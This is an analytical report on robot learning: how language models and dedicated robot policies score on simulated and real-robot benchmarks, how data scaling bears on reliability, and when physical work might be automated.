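A model that leads in simulation may not lead on real robots. NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, as on RoboArena, which uses real robots. The rankings agreed less on RoboDojo, which has both a simulated and a real-robot part. Of the ten models tested on both parts, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. But Chen and colleagues used different tasks in the two parts, so the simulator may not be the cause of the difference.

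### Language models that control robots through code

The models on RoboDojo's July leaderboard were all built or trained to output robot movements. Since September, general-purpose language models have overtaken them on several benchmarks. A language model can control a robot by writing code that moves the arm or closes the gripper. It uses camera images to write the code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an experiment with an earlier generation of these models. They did badly without ready-made functions from human programmers, but did much better when they could debug their code, try several solutions and save useful functions for later.

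Language models can also control robots without writing code. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave them several kinds of control, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts when it chose movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only select from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier version of the test.

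Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten attempts at each task in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

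GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks, including fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. That is remarkable for a system that learned the job from five attempts, but ten attempts per task are too few to show high reliability. Every model failed at the hard tasks. In 90 attempts across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

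Progress on real robots has also been fast. XDOF, a robotics company, gives each model 30 attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2% two months later. Success doubled, but failures fell by only about a quarter, from 80% to 59%. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

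Physical skill is still the weak point of language models used to control robots. In October, four of them were compared with dedicated robot models on a simulated test called RoboColiseum. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once the instructions mentioned the handles. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a set of tests based on real jobs such as making coffee and milk tea, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

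Language models are also slow. In one set of RoboColiseum attempts, the model made an average of 17 decisions in 32 minutes, or about one every two minutes, while π*0.6 sends 50 commands a second. When the testers no longer gave the model feedback on how far its movements had missed their targets, it needed 36 decisions and 58 minutes. The model therefore depends heavily on feedback and retries, which may take too long for a production line.

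Combining the two kinds of model might get around this. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra shares control with π0.5. The system succeeded 48% of the time on part of RoboDojo. This result isn't comparable with scores on the full leaderboard, but it suggests that a policy trained on demonstrations is still useful when a language model decides what to do.

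### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground combines results from many benchmarks in its Robot Intelligence Index. The company sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits when developers think that rankings matter and are changing quickly. Its scale resembles chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, its odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark are:

odds = 10^(d/400)

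A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds, or a 91% chance, of getting the higher score. An 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. On 23 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051, about 800 points above π0, a Physical Intelligence model that led the index in October 2024.

According to Playground, the top-ranked model's odds of beating π0 rose 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, and more than ninefold in the next three months. GPT-6.2 Astra, now first, and Claude Fable 5.2, now second, together raised the top score by 281 points in eight days in November, which multiplied the odds by five. Dedicated robot models kept improving at the slower pace of the previous two years, when the leader's odds doubled about every five months.

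These odds describe which model is likely to score higher, not how often a robot succeeds. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, π0 succeeded 1.5% of the time. A model that succeeded 9% of the time would beat it in almost every comparison while failing 91% of its attempts. Very small differences can also decide first place. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that in June a model from Spirit AI took the lead on RoboArena from Nvidia's after two days, with 1,924 points to 1,881. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced that benchmark to compare policies on real robots at different sites. If its points work like Playground's, Spirit's model had only about a 56% chance of winning a comparison against Nvidia's.

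Playground's other main measure is closer to reliability. It is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks changed most abruptly. Playground found no measurable progress on them during that year, but the best policy's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. This is notable because extra demonstrations helped least with tight tolerances in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

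Results on real robots are much lower. On the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, most of which goes on failed attempts. A packing station that handles 150 items an hour would handle 75 in those 30 minutes. Playground projects that the time and cost per completed task would fall to about a tenth if the model finished nine tasks in ten, so a single attempt must take about three minutes and cost roughly $12.

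### What drove the recent gains

The scaling laws suggest that further gains from demonstrations alone would require many more of them, but the latest gains came from general models built by OpenAI and Anthropic. These models, which also write software and answer questions, overtook robot models pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of physical work. A robot's success rate on an unfamiliar task can therefore rise quickly without a matching increase in robot demonstrations, which the curves fitted to demonstration data could not have predicted.

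Better programming explains part of the improvement. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and its robot rating, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the robot ratings of the two leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are 382 and 190 points higher than their coding results would suggest. Taking general intelligence scores into account barely changes these gaps. Google's coding results improved more between two versions of Gemini 4 than OpenAI's did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Google's robot rating rose 70 points while OpenAI's rose 317.

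Playground suggests that AI companies are now tuning their models specifically for robot use, but acknowledges that public results cannot show what caused the gains. If companies are doing this, they may have used robot demonstrations or simulated practice. The gains would then still depend on robot data, though perhaps far less than a dedicated robot model needs.

A better sense of space could also explain the gap, since coding tests hardly measure it. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) recalls that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as a model for using computers. Its demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee showed it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. On this account, some of its skill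 with robots was a by-product of training for other work.

Some dedicated robot models are weak, so comparisons with them also need care. According to Y Combinator's page on Robocurve, a start-up that builds robot tests, Claude Fable 5 sometimes beat the robot model MolmoAct2 at simple tasks. But MolmoAct2 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Most of the language models' wins over robot models have also been on unfamiliar tasks with little preparation. Nobody has shown a language model matching GEN-1's 99% success rate on a job that engineers had trained a robot specifically to do.

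### Why benchmarks can't show three nines

Benchmarks are good for ranking models and showing how fast the best ones improve, but they measure high reliability poorly. If the best policy's success rate rose from 81% to 99.9% on every task it already passed, it would fail those tasks 190 times less often, but Playground's 43% figure would not change because those tasks already count as passed.

The tests also include too few attempts to show how reliably a policy performs a single task. RoboDojo gives each policy ten attempts at each real task. Eight successes would reach an 80% threshold, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole real-robot test three times for three policies, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, but results on some individual tasks varied much more.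 The overall average is therefore a reasonable basis for ranking policies, although a customer usually wants to know the success rate on a particular task.

Competition can inflate the scores further. Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 60% on a task, and each gets ten attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds eight or more times is about 84%. If only the best result on each task counts, more tasks will therefore score 80% or higher as more teams enter, even if no robot has improved.

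Long tests are easier to run in simulation, but a simulator that models friction or the bending of a cable inaccurately could miss the rare failures that matter at 99.9% reliability. Another limitation of RoboDojo's simulated tasks is that even expert operators fail 24% of the time. Some of those failures may come from the time limits or controls, in which case a better policy could not remove all of them.

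Longer tests on real robots are practical if the organisers choose fewer tasks. RoboDojo's staff can run 180 real attempts in 202 minutes. Showing a 99.9% success rate on a task requires 3,000 attempts without a failure. At RoboDojo's pace, testing one policy this way would take about 1,000 hours, or 126 eight-hour shifts, for all 18 tasks, and seven shifts for a single task.

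## What the evidence implies for when physical work is automated

A scaling law relates failures to data, so using one to predict a date also requires an assumption about how fast companies collect data. Collection has sped up a lot this year. In August 2026, Figure announced in *Introducing Index* that its app was processing 30 minutes of uploaded video every second. By mid-September, according to 腾讯科技, Figure was claiming 35 minutes, which is about 50,000 hours a day, or 18 million a year. At that rate, Figure would match Generalist's half a million hours in ten days.

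### How much data companies will have

Some of this video is useless for training. *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张晓慧, 2026) describes how Figure screens the uploads, checks them for cheating, removes duplicates, rebalances the mix and adds labels. If half the video remained after this process, Figure would gain 9 million usable hours a year.

Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, thinks robots need about 100 million hours of data. He told the July forum that 董 covered that, with that much data, a robot might understand open-ended instructions and complete common tasks 70% to 80% of the time without special training. Figure would need almost five and a half years to collect that much at its September rate. Yao estimates that language models are trained on more than 10,000 times as much data as robot developers have. He also runs 觅蜂科技, a data company that AgiBot spun off in February, so he has a commercial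 reason to think robots need a lot of data.

张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*, reports that Yao's company expects to have 10 million hours of data by the end of 2026. Yao doubts that anyone can reach 100 million hours by adding more of today's collection sites, so his company is recruiting the public to wear recording devices for 45 yuan an hour. At that rate, 100 million hours would cost 4.5 billion yuan, or more than $600 million. Figure alone has promised to spend over $1 billion on data and computing within 12 months, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026). Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, describes another supplier, the start-up Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film themselves and has three leading AI laboratories among its customers.

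Cost is therefore unlikely to keep the industry from reaching 100 million hours of data, and supply is growing. Yao recalls that robot companies mostly talked about 10,000 hours in early 2025, 200,000 by the end of that year and a million in 2026. Some customers now ask him for 10 million. Generalist's dataset grew about 1.85-fold in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, a pace that doubles it roughly every six months. If Figure's rate of collection doubled that often, it would reach 100 million hours in about a year and a half, around the middle of 2028.

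### Two scenarios

Suppose the total amount of data keeps doubling every six months and failures follow a power law with no floor. The time needed for each further nine is then:

years per nine = 0.5 × log₂(10)/α ≈ 1.66/α

At an exponent of 0.7, each additional nine of reliability takes 27 times as much data. That is 4.7 doublings, or about 2.4 years if data doubles every six months. At an exponent of 0.25, it takes 10,000 times as much data, or about 6.6 years. Each nine needs far more data than the last, but the time between them stays constant because the data grows exponentially.

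Both exponents have some support. Lin and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.68 on their mouse task, but they used demonstrations of that same task. Figure and Yao are collecting pretraining data, for which the rough estimates are about 0.3 for EgoScale and Xiaomi and lower for DYNA-2. The slower scenario is therefore the better guide to what more video alone would do.

The next table starts from Yao's estimate, taking the middle of his range, and assumes that the industry has 100 million hours by mid-2028.

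| Success on common tasks | Hours, exponent 0.7 | Date | Hours, exponent 0.25 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 million | mid-2028 | 100 million | mid-2028 |
| 90% | 370 million | mid-2029 | 3.9 billion | early 2031 |
| 99% | 9.9 billion | late 2031 | 39 trillion | late 2037 |
| 99.9% | 270 billion | early 2034 | 390,000 trillion | mid-2044 |

The hours of data required are more informative than the projected dates. At 45 yuan an hour, 9.9 billion hours would cost more than $60 billion, which the largest technology companies could perhaps pay between them. But 39 trillion hours is about as much time as everyone on Earth combined spends awake in ten months. The amount of data would stop doubling long before it reached that total, so if the exponent is 0.25, collecting video will not get robots to 99% on common tasks by 2037 or later.

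Working robots could supply some of the data without anyone paying for it by the hour. A robot that works 20 hours a day records about 7,300 hours a year, so a million robots would record 7.3 billion. Manufacturers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures in *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), a summary of an article the magazine published in October. If shipments doubled every year, they would reach about a million a year in 2031. The faster scenario requires 9.9 billion hours at about that time, but customers would first have to buy many robots that fail more than 1% of the time.

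These dates are for the average success rate across common tasks in unfamiliar places. A robot that practises one job at one workstation can reach the same success rate much sooner, as AgiBot's tablet line suggests. The starting point, 75% success from 100 million hours, is one man's estimate. If the true figure were 50%, every later date would slip by about nine months in the faster scenario and two years in the slower one.

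### How a better method, a new sensor or a floor changes the dates

A method that halves failures at every dataset size brings each target forward by the same amount, which is nine months in the faster scenario and two years in the slower one. Better methods therefore save more time when extra data reduces failures more slowly. With GEN-1, failures on Generalist's three reported tasks fell 36-fold in five months, mostly for reasons other than extra data. Achieving that with more data alone would have taken almost four years in the faster scenario and ten in the slower one.

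If the data grew more slowly, the dates would be later. If it doubled once a year instead of twice, each additional nine of reliability would take 4.7 years at an exponent of 0.7 and 13.3 years at 0.25. If Figure kept collecting 18 million hours a year, it would need more than 500 years to go from 100 million hours to 9.9 billion.

A floor on the failure rate slightly delays the early reliability targets and makes the later ones unreachable. With a floor of 0.5%, robots in the faster scenario would still reach 99%, about nine months later than without the floor, but would never reach 99.9%. If the floor exists because robots cannot feel what they are holding, and a touch sensor lowers it to 0.05%, they could reach 99.9% in about late 2034.

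That calculation overstates the sensor's benefit, because the video that companies already have doesn't record touch. A model that needs touch would have to learn about it from a new and much smaller dataset. Some companies have started collecting this data. At the July forum, a co-founder of Genesis AI said his team combines first-person video and robot data with recordings from touch-sensing gloves.

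### Why some forecasters expect two to five years

Generalist bases its optimism on the history of language models. GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but was hard to turn into a product, whereas its larger successor GPT-3 was good enough to write advertising copy. Later models were good enough for harder work. Generalist sees GEN-1 as a similar step and expects each new generation to master more complex tasks.

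The comparison describes progress reasonably well, but errors matter less in advertising copy than in many physical jobs. An editor can throw away a bad draft in seconds, but a factory can't dismiss a cracked phone screen so easily. Robots will need a higher success rate than GPT-3 had before many physical jobs are worth automating.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives another reason to expect rapid progress. According to the newsletter savvymonk, he argues that once a model can recombine skills, its abilities grow faster than one would expect from the amount of data. A robot that can open drawers and place objects might then not need separate recordings for each new appliance. This would help it attempt more kinds of task, though not necessarily do each one more reliably.

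The panellists in Shanghai gave dates for a "ChatGPT moment" in robotics.

| Panellist | Organisation | Years from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Maoqing | AgiBot | 2 |
| Tony Zhao | Sunday Robotics | under 3 |
| Ma Yecheng | Dyna Robotics | 4 |
| Zhang Zhengyou | Tencent | 3 to 5 |
| Ren Zhiyi | Physical Intelligence | 4 to 5 |
| Xu Danfei | Georgia Tech | 5 |

Yao said his date depends mainly on data, and the date fits the arithmetic above, which has 100 million hours arriving in 2028. Zhang doubts that one breakthrough will be enough. He thinks robotics still lacks a standard design like the one behind language models, and that progress depends on steady work on data, deployment, recovery from failure, simulation and hardware. Ren said that before he joined Physical Intelligence, he would have guessed ten years. He may have since seen persuasive results there or absorbed his employer's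 confidence.

Even if Yao's date is right, robots would need to succeed only 70% to 80% of the time to meet his definition. Raising the success rate from 75% to 99% means cutting failures 25-fold. Ma said at the forum that a robot with a low success rate has little commercial value. The panel was therefore mostly forecasting when robots will be able to do a broad range of tasks, which could be years before most of that work is profitable.

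Playground makes the boldest forecast, based on its Robot Intelligence Index. If the pace of improvement since September holds for a year, the best language model would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, up from one in ten now. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter.

Playground's two projections imply that when a model's odds on the index rise tenfold, its odds of completing one of these tasks rise about fourfold. Reaching 90% success would then take more than four years at the slower pace, compared with one year at the recent pace. If the same relation held at higher success rates, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, would take about six months at the recent pace and a little over two years at the slower one. Playground rightly does not extend its forecast that far. The recent pace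 covers only three months, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the gain. Playground also can't tell from public results what caused the gain. But if the gain needed little new robot data, a forecast based only on hours of video could be much too slow.

### Why others expect ten years or more

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disputes how soon. He estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large image-and-text model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

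That comparison has quickly become outdated. At 24 hours a day, 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Figure claims to record about 2,100 years of human experience every year. It would close the gap in 48 years at its September rate, or in about three if the rate doubled every six months.

Video doesn't include the robot's motor commands, and Goldberg's article describes recovering precise finger movements from it as extremely difficult. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. EgoScale and Helix 2.5 have since shown that rough estimates of human movement can help a robot a great deal. Neither result comes close to 99% reliability, however, so Goldberg could still be right about the precision needed to go beyond that level.

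Goldberg recommends putting robots to work now by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as calculating an arm's path from its geometry. The working robots would then collect the data that general-purpose robots will need. His company, Ambi Robotics, does this with parcel sorters, so he has a stake in the argument. Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels. If those 22 years cover all the sorting, each machine handled about 520 parcels an hour. Goldberg says they drop one a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%, which is evidently good enough for Ambi's customers because people deal with the dropped parcels.

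Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums, thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he singles out Figure and Tesla for relying on video. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

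Brooks also rejects the comparison with language and images. He argues that learning worked there because engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and transmit speech, text and pictures without losing the important information, and that nobody has done the same for touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in March 2025 called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem".

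The best reply to Brooks comes from the Robot Olympics, whose designer, Benjie Holson, works with him at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI. Physical Intelligence's robots did some of the challenges without the force sensors Holson had expected them to need, but their average success rate was 52%. The match experiment suggests why this matters, because the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match but was slow and clumsy without touch. On a production line, that would mean missed cycles and dropped parts. Robots may therefore be able to do more tasks without touch than Brooks expects, though he may still be right that they won't do them reliably.

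Adding touch is also a hardware problem. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none of them can withstand heavy use. If that remains true, a robot's failure rate could rise as its fingertips wear out, no matter how well it is trained.

The researchers in MIT Technology Review's article object to the whole approach. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, says the idea that more data is the answer is fundamentally flawed, and thinks robots are ten years away from doing useful work in homes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that the methods behind language models do not carry over to robots. He said in January that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful.

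LeCun's argument looks weaker now that two general-purpose language models lead Playground's index. Those models are still slow and clumsy, but they are good at understanding what a task requires, which is part of what LeCun said was missing. Hurst can point to the robots customers use. According to the summary, Agility's deployed robots only do simple jobs such as moving bins, and 1X's $20,000 Neo home robot needs a remote operator for most tasks.

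The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Yao's robot in 2028 could attempt most household chores and fail at a quarter of them, which would be compatible with Hurst's view that robots won't do useful work in homes until about 2036. The remaining disagreement is about how long it will take to raise the success rate from 75% to 99%, and whether video, practice or touch will bring that about.

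### Which work comes first

The success rate a robot needs before automation pays depends heavily on who clears up its failures. Take again a robot that attempts 150 tasks an hour, with a worker who needs two minutes to clear each failure. If failures never overlapped, one worker could look after two robots at 90% success, 20 at 99% and 200 at 99.9%. Reaching 99% achieves most of the saving in labour, so a company has little reason to wait for 99.9% if a failure only takes up two minutes of a worker's time.

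Repeated tasks in arranged workplaces are therefore likely to be automated first, and some already have been. Results from AgiBot's tablet line and Dyna's towel folding suggest that success rates of 99% or more are possible on such tasks without another hundredfold increase in pretraining data. The pace of automation will depend largely on how long each installation takes. If every factory needs months of preparation, as AgiBot's did, even very reliable robots will spread slowly.

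Varied industrial work, such as packing mixed orders, is likely to follow over several years. Robots need broad skills as well as practice for this work because new products keep creating new problems. But failures usually cost little, and one remote worker can help robots in many warehouses. If that worker can free a stuck bag in ten seconds, companies can start using robots at success rates well below 99%. Work such as fitting parts on a moving assembly line will take longer to automate because one mistake can stop the whole line.

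Homes are the most varied setting for robots and the one where they get the least help. A household robot that does 20 chores a day would fail twice a day at 90% success, once every five days at 99% and about once every seven weeks at 99.9%. The owner has to deal with each failure unless a remote operator can. Two failures a day might be tolerable for laundry, and in the scenarios above robots reach 90% on common tasks between 2029 and 2031. Cooking and helping a frail person out of a chair need several more nines of reliability, and robots reach even 99.9% before 2040 only in the faster scenario.

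Automation will also replace parts of jobs rather than whole jobs. A warehouse worker picks, packs, clears jams, replaces torn labels and notices when a pallet is about to fall. Robots might pick and pack with 99% reliability while people do the other tasks and handle the robots' failures. Waymo similarly has remote staff who guide its cars through unfamiliar situations. As robots learn from people's corrections, the work left for people shrinks to the rarest problems.

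Even reliable robots would take time to spread. Brooks uses driverless cars as his example in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars there. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes even longer. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, lists cost and dexterity as hurdles.

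Robot makers can point to fast growth in production. AgiBot built six prototypes in 2023 and had made 15,000 robots by June 2026. Robot arms also don't need a city's permission to do tasks such as folding towels, and a factory can try one at a single workstation. These are good reasons to expect robot arms to spread faster than driverless cars did. But fitting each robot to its job still takes work, and a model that succeeds 99% of the time on its first day would shorten that work far more than one that starts at 75%.
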